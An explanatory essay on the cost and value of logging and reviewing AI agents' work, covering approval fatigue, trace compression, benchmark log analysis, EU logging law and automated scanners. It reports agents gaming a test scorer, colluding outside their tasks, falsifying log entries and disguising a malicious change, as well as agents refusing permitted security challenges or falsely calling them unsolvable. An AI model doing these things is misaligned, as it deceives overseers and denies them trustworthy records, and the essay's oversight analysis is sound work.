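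Writing a plan at the start of a run looks like a better use of money. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that planning shortened runs for the strongest models. It lengthened them for the weakest, partly because it kept some runs from ending too early. A 300-token plan costs about 2 cents in a 60-step run on GPT-6.2 Astra, including re-reading. Late in the run, with 75,000 tokens of context, each step costs 3 cents in cache reads alone, so the plan pays for itself if it saves one of those steps.

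Weinberger and Hozez judge efficiency by the cost per successful task, which is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If the invoice run costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $6.25. If rationales add $1.10 per run, the success rate must rise to almost 98% to keep the cost per success the same, and few rules requiring rationales are likely to raise it that much.

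This test is too strict when a failure costs more than another run. If a wrong match costs the company $1,000, the rationales are worth the price of their tokens if they lower the chance of a wrong match by just over a tenth of a percentage point. An experiment would need many thousands of runs to detect such a small change, so a company could reasonably require rationales for risky decisions without proof that they help.

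Explanations might also save reading time. An hour with the rationales is much better than ten with the full trace, provided the rationales point to the right places. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. Six practitioners at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, discussed reports in which an agent explained why a test had failed. They valued the log extracts, which showed them where to look, but found parts of the reports repetitive and recommended hiding the agent's reasoning steps at first. Six people discussing two failures can't settle the question, but they were experienced and investigate such failures as part of their work.

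Requiring the agent to explain only its 11 exceptions avoids most of the cost. At 300 tokens each, the explanations cost 13 cents to write, and the manager can read them in about ten minutes.

### Can a trace be shorter without losing anything?

Some of the largest savings come from changing the format. At Westermo, logs took up most of the agent's context, and keeping only the time and message from each entry cut their size by about 80%. These logs came from the equipment under test, so the figure doesn't measure how much an agent's own trace would shrink.

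Savings across an agent's whole workload seem to be smaller. *Notation Matters* (2026) tested compact alternatives to JSON, the usual format for tool calls and results. One reduced total tokens by up to 27%, but accuracy was up to 14 percentage points lower than with JSON. Models have seen a lot of JSON in training, so an unfamiliar format can cause enough mistakes to outweigh the token savings.

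Other methods remove old material from what the agent reads. *TraceLite* (Lyu, 2026) kept recent tool output as text, turned older output into compact images and dropped material that the agent no longer needed. This cut input tokens by 33% and cost by 21%, while the agent solved 78% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* reviews earlier work in which deleting redundant or outdated material cut input by 40% to 60% with similar results. Agents solved as many problems when old tool output was hidden as when a model summarised it, and hiding it cost about half as much as leaving everything in.

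With these methods, the logger can still keep the full trace while the agent works from a shorter version. *PRO-LONG* (2026) also gives the agent a complete log in a file outside its context, which it searches when it needs something. Rationales could be handled the same way. If the software moved each one to a file as soon as the agent wrote it, the agent would never re-read it, and the cached bill in the worked example would fall from $1.10 to 72 cents. But the agent would lose any benefit it gets from seeing its earlier explanations.

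The log of a coding session can exceed ten thousand lines. Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, describe a program that keeps a complete transcript with numbered lines and produces shorter views that refer back to those numbers. In their tests, another AI model that read these views needed a third to a half as many tokens and learned slightly more from the traces.

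Whatever the method, shortening is riskier for some parts of a trace than for others. A loose summary of a paragraph is usually good enough, but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that changing one character of a file path or identifier can make a later action fail. An invoice number with one wrong character causes a similar problem for a reviewer.

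### Storage and privacy

Storing traces is cheap. At about four characters per token, a 200,000-token trace takes up 0.8 megabytes. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day to store files for its search tool, with the first gigabyte free. At that rate, one trace costs less than 3 cents a year, or 19 cents over the seven years that American auditors must keep their files. Plain archive storage usually costs much less.

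A company with a thousand such runs a day would accumulate about 270 gigabytes in a year. Storing that much would cost roughly $10,000 a year at OpenAI's rate. Rationales at $1.10 a run would cost about $400,000 a year.

Commercial monitoring services may charge more because they also index and display the data. The tianpan.co post cites unnamed industry reports that bills rose by 40% to 200% after companies began logging their agents. Without a named source, these figures justify little more than a company checking its own bill.

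The price of storage doesn't include the risk of holding the data. A trace of the invoice run would contain suppliers' bank details, employees' names and perhaps a password that a tool printed by mistake. Only a few people can see these in the finance system, but the logger copies them to a place where engineers may look every day. To use invented figures, if a company has a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs it $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, as much as the storage costs. A real company would struggle to estimate its own figures.

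The model provider may hold another copy of the trace. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none. If the company using the agent deleted its own traces after 90 days, where the law allows it, about a quarter as much data would be exposed as if it kept them for a year.

Blanking out sensitive details also lowers the risk, but it can remove what a reviewer needs, as it did with the search terms in AAIF's sample record. For the invoice run, the logger could record each invoice's number and a digital fingerprint instead of the invoice itself. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file. The finance manager could then look up the original in a system she already has permission to use, and an engineer reading the log would not see anyone's bank details.

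## Do people who review agents' work check its substance?

A trace short enough to read is little use if the finance manager approves it without reading it. The Copenhagen nurses had only 28 items on their list and still marked conversations as done that never took place. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have even more reason to approve it without checking.

### How review turns into box-ticking

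Suppose a company runs 20 agents and each one asks for permission 15 times an hour. A single reviewer gets 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Almost all of them are harmless, so approving is almost always right, and refusing delays work that somebody is waiting for. Each request also comes with a fluent explanation that looks complete. By the afternoon, the reviewer will probably approve requests before she finishes reading them. The usual name for this decline in scrutiny is approval fatigue.

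In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. They expect reviewers to trust the output too much, then to approve by reflex, and eventually to lose the skills needed to judge the work. This can go unnoticed for a long time, because a reviewer who approves everything gets much the same results as a careful one until a bad request arrives.

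In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand a task to an agent get less practice at it and follow less of what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in on the rare occasions when it matters. Bainbridge made this argument about automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when training models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward smooth text over careful work.

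Some of these claims have better support than others. Several studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that people take fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. The claim that supervising agents wears down the ability to supervise them rests mostly on research into older automation and on developers' own accounts of losing concentration. An early study also found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is not much like reviewing an agent. The training problem is a hypothesis. Reid and colleagues also argue from known effects, such as decision fatigue, and have no new data on agents.

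People might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to keep track of a plan and authorize actions partway through it. That is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

### How often do people say yes?

Some of the most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

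Many users set the agent to act without asking for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

Anthropic also tested whether people were paying attention to permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a coding environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

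The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than people with something to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that people tire of confirming actions but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Even if real users were three times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still miss more than half.

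Users review plans more closely than individual requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections must be changes of mind rather than caught mistakes, but users who reject so many plans are evidently reading them. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted. A single command is much harder to judge without knowing what the agent did before it.

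People also review agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

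This is evidence against the idea that people simply stop caring, although interruptions measure attention only loosely. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Also, someone who has switched off the requests can object while the agent is working only by interrupting it.

Approval rates may also be high because most actions are fine. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, although Claude did the classifying. Approving a change after a glance may be sensible if it is easy to undo, but it is worrying if users check irreversible actions just as briefly.

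### Does seeing the reasoning help?

A written explanation might give a reviewer something to check, or it might only reassure her. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, giving high school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups and showed each group different material alongside the answers.

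| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and about as many of the wrong ones. The reasoning therefore helped them on balance, which is a milder result than the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But it didn't help them catch wrong answers, which is largely what a company employs a reviewer to do.

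People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated how well the material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The full reasoning received the lowest share of favorable ratings, 56.5%. The one-sided argument received the highest, 83%, although a different model had written it afterwards and it had no connection with how the AI reached its answer. This is a problem for any rule that requires agents to explain themselves, because reviewers may prefer the explanation from which they learn least about what happened.

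*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to the finance manager's job. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online pizza order and believed it, although the cart held two.

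In their second study, the researchers tried several ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized wrong results 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. But participants who accepted a wrong result often said the process had looked reasonable.

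The third study tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Some results are more encouraging. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about ten runs of a coding agent. They were faster and more accurate with a visual version of the trace, which the researchers had built themselves, than with the agent's ordinary logs. But the participants knew from the questions what to look for, and a reviewer who doesn't know whether anything is wrong has no such help.

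Whether a report recommends a decision may matter as much as its format. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that supporting information can help people check an AI's answers, but that they missed errors when it came with a recommended decision. This suggests that an agent should show the manager the two amounts that differ and leave out its opinion that the difference is harmless. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people trusted flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, so a manager who expects the accounts to be clean may not look hard at a report that confirms this.

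### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Programmers use agents more than most people do. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools. Nearly half of those users did not trust the output, and two-thirds said half-finished solutions gave them more debugging to do. In another survey, less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what the agents produced.

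Developers may distrust an agent's code and still not check all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb, and an observation of four engineers whose engagement fell as a task went on. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption is reasonable when somebody else wrote the tests, but if the same agent wrote both, it may have built the same misunderstanding into each, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

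Reviewers may also have more changes to review. Anthropic says its business customers' developers complete about 25% more code changes when an automated check replaces the permission requests. If total review time stays the same, each change gets a fifth less time.

Surveys and interviews can't show how many defects reviewers let through. A company could find out by comparing changes written by agents with changes of similar size and risk written by people. It would record how long reviewers spent on each change, what they questioned, and which defects were found after release. Approval times alone could mislead, since a quick approval may mean the change was simple.

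### When polish costs nothing

Reviewers of all kinds have used a document's polish as a clue to the quality of the work behind it. Suppose half of all authors are careful and always produce a polished paper, while careless authors do so one time in five. Five out of six polished papers then come from careful authors, so a busy reviewer does fairly well by trusting polish. Once AI lets every careless author produce a polished paper, only half come from careful authors, and reviewers can no longer use polish to tell the two groups apart.

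Length and reference lists can also become weaker evidence of careful work. A list of plausible references used to be decent evidence that the author had at least looked something up. The Next Web reports on a study in *The Lancet* that checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one was still small in the first weeks of 2026, at one in 277, but it had risen from one in 2,828 in 2023.

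Scientific publishing shows how this affects the people who check. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

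Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap. But the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns. If the growth comes mostly from more people submitting one or two papers each, a limit per person won't slow it much either.

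Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, and that even rejected papers count toward it. This is a fair criticism, because a researcher who uses AI to get good results in days faces the same limit as someone producing filler. The cap limits the moderators' workload, but it doesn't help them tell good research from filler.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also limits volume but tries to test understanding too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the rules for 2027. Authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the organizers post every paper publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public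 list shows 1,665.

STOC's organizers worried that people could now generate a paper on an important problem without understanding it, and then be unable to answer basic questions about it at the conference. So each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work, and the conference's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video would take about 560 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours each if the 99 committee members split the videos evenly.

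A talk is a better clue than a polished paper to whether an author understands the work, because a talk still takes a person's time, and much less if the author understands it. But an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, so live questions would be a harder test. The organizers call their rules experiments, and authors won't hear which papers the committee has accepted until February 2027.

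Making an agent explain its work doesn't have the same effect, because it can easily produce another page of fluent explanation whether or not the work is sound. The company can instead ask the person who approved the work to explain it. If the finance manager has to tell her boss how the agent matched the invoices and why it listed those eleven, both of them will soon find out whether she checked. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's findings on accountability.

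### Telling attention from reflex

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. An attentive reviewer rejects eight of those, along with 22 harmless ones that worried her. A bored reviewer rejects 30 requests at random and most likely catches none of the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

A company can use planted errors to distinguish reviewers who check the substance of requests from those who just approve them. It inserts requests it knows are bad, makes sure that approving them has no effect, and counts how many each reviewer rejects. It also has to count the harmless requests each reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Each reviewer needs many tests, since one who catches 15 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 53% to 89%.

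The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices a command to delete a database may still miss a payment file from the wrong year. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. People with plenty of time first establish the right answer, and the company then measures how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload. If reviewers often miss it, that suggests the problem is their workload rather than their skill.

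Other signs are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review time drops while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer may get faster because she knows the work better, so these signs are most useful for deciding when to run a proper test. The researchers also warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to look good on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the page open for a minute before clicking.

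Reading everything can be worthwhile early on, even if nobody could keep it up. Participants in the aquarium study expected to learn with more use what the agent could do and where to concentrate their checks. The finance manager might notice in the first few runs that her agent guesses when it can't find an exchange rate, and look for that from then on. At four hours for a trace of 75,000 tokens, reading five runs in full would take her half a working week. Tests with planted errors could show when she catches as many problems by checking selected parts as she did by reading everything. She would need to repeat the test when the company changes the model, since the new one may make different mistakes.

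Reid and colleagues also want companies to set a maximum load for each reviewer, and to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. In the example of 20 agents and 300 requests an hour, a reviewer who needs a minute for each request can handle 60 an hour. The company would have to hire four more reviewers or stop sending four-fifths of the requests for review.

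## What would be lost without the complete record?

The finance manager will probably never open most of her agent's trace, so the company might save only the agent's report and the entries it cites. That would be enough until someone needed to know how the agent had reached its result. The explanation might not be in the report, and by then nobody could record the run.

### Good and bad work can give the same result

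Suppose the agent's list of eleven unmatched invoices is correct. The agent may have compared every invoice with the payments, or it may have found and copied a list an employee had already made. The manager gets the same eleven invoices either way, but copying won't work next month if there is no list to find.

People who test AI agents have the same difficulty. They use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, and usually publish only the share of tasks that an agent got right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that such scores can mislead people in three ways:

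- The score may misstate what the agent can do. Some web-browsing agents found a benchmark's answers online and copied them, which made their scores too high. On another benchmark, a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low.
- The ability may not carry over to real work. In one study, the people who maintain the software would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed a programming benchmark.
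- The score may hide dangerous behavior. A coding agent that makes a small typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of the company's code both fail the task, and both score zero.

Kirgis and colleagues collected these examples from hundreds of logs and from reports by organizations that test AI for safety. The examples show that all three problems occur, but a collection of known cases can't show how common the problems are.

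### An airline test with 25 faulty tasks

Their own case study better shows how much a log can change our understanding. It uses τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline and another AI model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes bookings, and it has to follow the airline's written policy.

An airline would want its agent to handle the same request correctly every time, so the benchmark's usual score estimates the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in all five of five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt gets all five right only 33% of the time.

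Thirteen models averaged 20.8%. Kirgis and colleagues then looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the stronger agents did worse. They had AI models compare the logs with the answer key, and checked each task by hand because the models flagged too many. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine of them, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking without a valid reason. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

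The models averaged 40.0% on the other 25 tasks, so the original score had understated their reliability by nearly half. The two averages imply that the models scored less than 2% on the faulty tasks.

This method risks circularity because the researchers found suspicious tasks partly by looking for failures, and removing tasks that agents fail will always raise the average. If some of the 25 tasks were merely hard, 40.0% is too high. But a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. Removing only those 20 would still raise the average to between 33% and 35%.

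The logs also revealed a weakness that the overall scores did not show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer had instructions to press the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline would want to know about a difference that large before choosing a model.

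One objection is that better benchmarks would make the logs unnecessary. A careful person could have found some of these faults without logs by comparing the answer key with the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will take. That argument is more convincing for long, open-ended tasks than for a mistake in an answer key.

Another objection, that only the outcome matters in real life, has some merit for a task that nobody will repeat. But a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, and the finance manager wants to know whether she can use her agent again next month.

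Kirgis and colleagues argue that analyzing logs costs less than running more tests, because the AI model goes through the full text only a few times, while an agent does so at every step. Critics could still object that having a model read million-token logs several times is expensive, and that the money would be better spent on more test runs. But Kirgis and colleagues also think a close reading of a few logs is worth more than extra runs. They are probably right about the airline benchmark, because more runs of the same 50 tasks would only have measured the misleading 20.8% more precisely.

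### Investigators can't tell in advance what they will need

Unlike benchmark researchers, accident investigators usually can't choose their questions before they start, and an accident may raise questions that nobody anticipated when the company set up its logging.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records on its premises over six days. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

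The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' visible reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

They could also partly explain the motive, which the break-in alone would not have revealed. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

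How METR got the transcripts is good evidence for keeping more than seems relevant. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set.

On their last visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had organized much of the others' work. They had assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and might never have corrected the mistake if OpenAI had kept only the transcripts that matched its first search.

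The records still had gaps:

- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times and had exact ones for only 20 actions to check their method against.
- Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the week it studied.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had altered other records successfully.

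Several important questions were outside the agreed scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how training had produced this behavior. METR had earlier published a longer list of questions for such investigations. According to The Decoder, one was whether the agent would have done something even worse in different circumstances. Investigators can't answer that from a log of what happened. They would need to test the same model in new situations, which METR couldn't do because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it. After a serious incident, a company may need to give investigators access to the model as well as the log.

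Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. As a result, the investigators were less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler incident that people could study by hand.

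### How far does the argument go?

Someone could use the argument from unforeseen questions to justify recording anything, because any detail might turn out to matter. Anyone using it therefore has to estimate how likely that is. Suppose a long trace costs about 3 cents a year to store, as estimated earlier, and there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will need it. Storing it is worthwhile if having it then would be worth more than $300, before counting the risk of a leak. A trace of an agent that pays suppliers could easily pass that test, while a trace of one that suggests names for meeting rooms probably would not.

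The loss also depends on whether anyone could get the same information elsewhere. The company keeps its invoices in the finance system, so the log only needs to identify the version the agent used. But if the agent took an exchange rate from a website, the page may have changed by the following week. The company may also have updated the agent's instructions or switched to another model. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for the log, since it may take different steps.

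An agent's instructions are easy to overlook because they don't come from the agent. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can be spread among the benchmark, the software around the agent and the company that provides the model. An investigator who has every tool call but not the instructions may be unable to tell whether the agent disobeyed a rule or never received it. A requirement to record every step may therefore leave out information the agent had before its first step, and it can also produce copies of files that the company already has.

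### What if the agent chooses what to keep?

If a company saves space by having an agent keep only the important parts of its run, the agent may leave out the details that would reveal a mistake it hasn't detected. For example, if it opens last year's payment file by accident, it may record "payment file opened" and leave out the date.

An agent may also mislead people deliberately. METR found that one agent in the Hugging Face incident had made a malicious change to a program and given it an innocent-sounding description. Someone who read only the description would have had no reason to look at the change.

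Passive logging deals with much of this problem because the agent doesn't write the entries. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes software that adds a recording layer to the functions an agent uses. The software makes an entry when a function call starts and another when it finishes or fails. It can also record the text the agent exchanges with its model, along with any contact with websites, databases and files.

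AlSayyad and colleagues' software still involves some selection, because it stores summaries of many inputs and results instead of the full text. But a person chose the selection rules before the run, and they apply whether or not an entry makes the agent look bad. The paper describes the design but does not test whether the logs help anyone find mistakes.

Software like this runs inside the same program as the agent, so an agent that could change the program might be able to interfere with the logging. METR has already found falsified entries from experiments in which agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. A company can reduce the risk by promptly copying each entry to a system that the agent can't change. It can also compare the log with records held by others, such as the bank's list of payments.

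Even a log that nobody has altered is incomplete, because a model's visible reasoning may not show everything that drove its decisions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The requirement would probably not cover an agent that only matches invoices.

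High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text of the rule. The Act does not ask for every step. The logs must cover events that help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- monitor the system after it goes on sale;
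- monitor it while an organization is using it.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. These systems must be able to log when each use starts and ends, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use it in their work. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same six-month minimum for deployers.

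None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of the logging rules.

The rules have exceptions. A high-risk system already in use when they start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission can also relax some requirements for AI in products where other safety laws give at least as much protection.

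### Does anyone have to read the log?

The Act never expressly says that a person must read the log. Its rules on oversight come closest.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Must a person read the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log relevant events | Provider | No |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | No |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Deployer | Not expressly |
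| Monitor the system according to its instructions | Deployer | Only if the instructions require it |

The wording of Article 26 on activemind.legal leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources for oversight. A deployer could have someone read a sample of the logs each week, or have a person look only when software raises an alert. But some systems would be hard to monitor properly without using their logs, so a company that only stores them may still break the rules on monitoring.

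Forgotten logs seem a realistic prospect. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that most medium-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. Such a company could formally meet a retention requirement and still have nothing useful to give an investigator.

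### Keeping a record without reading it

A reason to keep a log isn't necessarily a reason to read it. In the airline study, 13 models attempted 50 tasks at least five times each, producing at least 3,250 conversations. The researchers needed all of them to calculate the scores, but they used the pattern of failures to decide where to look first. METR's investigators needed a large archive because they didn't know which parts would matter, but they still read only a small part of it themselves.

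Neither case gives much support to longer agent reports. METR's questions arose after the attack, so the agents could not have known to answer them in a report written at the time, and some of those agents were trying to hide what they had done. A more detailed report also wouldn't fix omissions, because the same agent would be choosing the details.

A written rationale still makes sense for a risky decision, such as accepting a match even though the amounts differ. If the provider doesn't reveal the model's reasoning, the log will show the decision but no reason for it. A sentence written at the time gives an investigator something to check.

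Some benefits depend on reading the log promptly. In August, METR's investigators explained an attack that had happened in July. To stop an attack, a person or program has to notice the signs while it is still happening. An unread log may even do harm if it makes people feel safer, as the Nimrod's safety case did. A manager who knows the company records everything might check less carefully, assuming that any mistake will come to light.

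How long to keep a log depends on when problems are likely to appear. If a supplier disputes a payment after eleven months, a company that deletes its traces after six will have only the agent's report to rely on. For the invoice agent, it would make more sense to keep the trace until the period for disputing the payment has passed, and then delete it unless a dispute is still open.

The company can also test the archive from time to time. It could pick a run from several months ago and ask an accountant who wasn't involved to find out how the agent matched a particular invoice. This small version of the experienced-auditor test would show whether someone can find the right trace and follow it without reading the thousands of others.

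## Can software read the traces instead?

METR's investigators had AI agents do most of their reading, since no person could have finished the Hugging Face transcripts. A company could similarly have software read every trace each day and send people only the ones that look wrong. Whether the finance manager can rely on this depends on how many faults the software misses and how many sound runs it flags.

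### How automated reading works

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on current practice among people who test AI. The paper uses the word "scanner" for any program that looks for a pattern in logs. A scanner may be a simple text search or a language model with written instructions.

Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. Agents had scored lower than expected, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores. They went through seven steps:

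1. They defined the purpose, which was to find anything that made the scores misleading.
2. They collected the logs and removed empty and unfinished runs. This left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. They read some low-scoring runs themselves. Several agents had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. They narrowed the question to how often agents refused.
5. They built a scanner. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways, so they had a language model sort each run into one of four groups, from no refusal to outright refusal. At first the model sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of classifying the run, and they had to clarify its instructions.
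6. They checked the scanner against 400 runs that a researcher had labeled by hand. It chose the right group 99.0% of the time.
7. They used the results to count refusals by each model.

The check also turned up agents that had given up after claiming a challenge was unsolvable. The researchers added this behavior to their definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.

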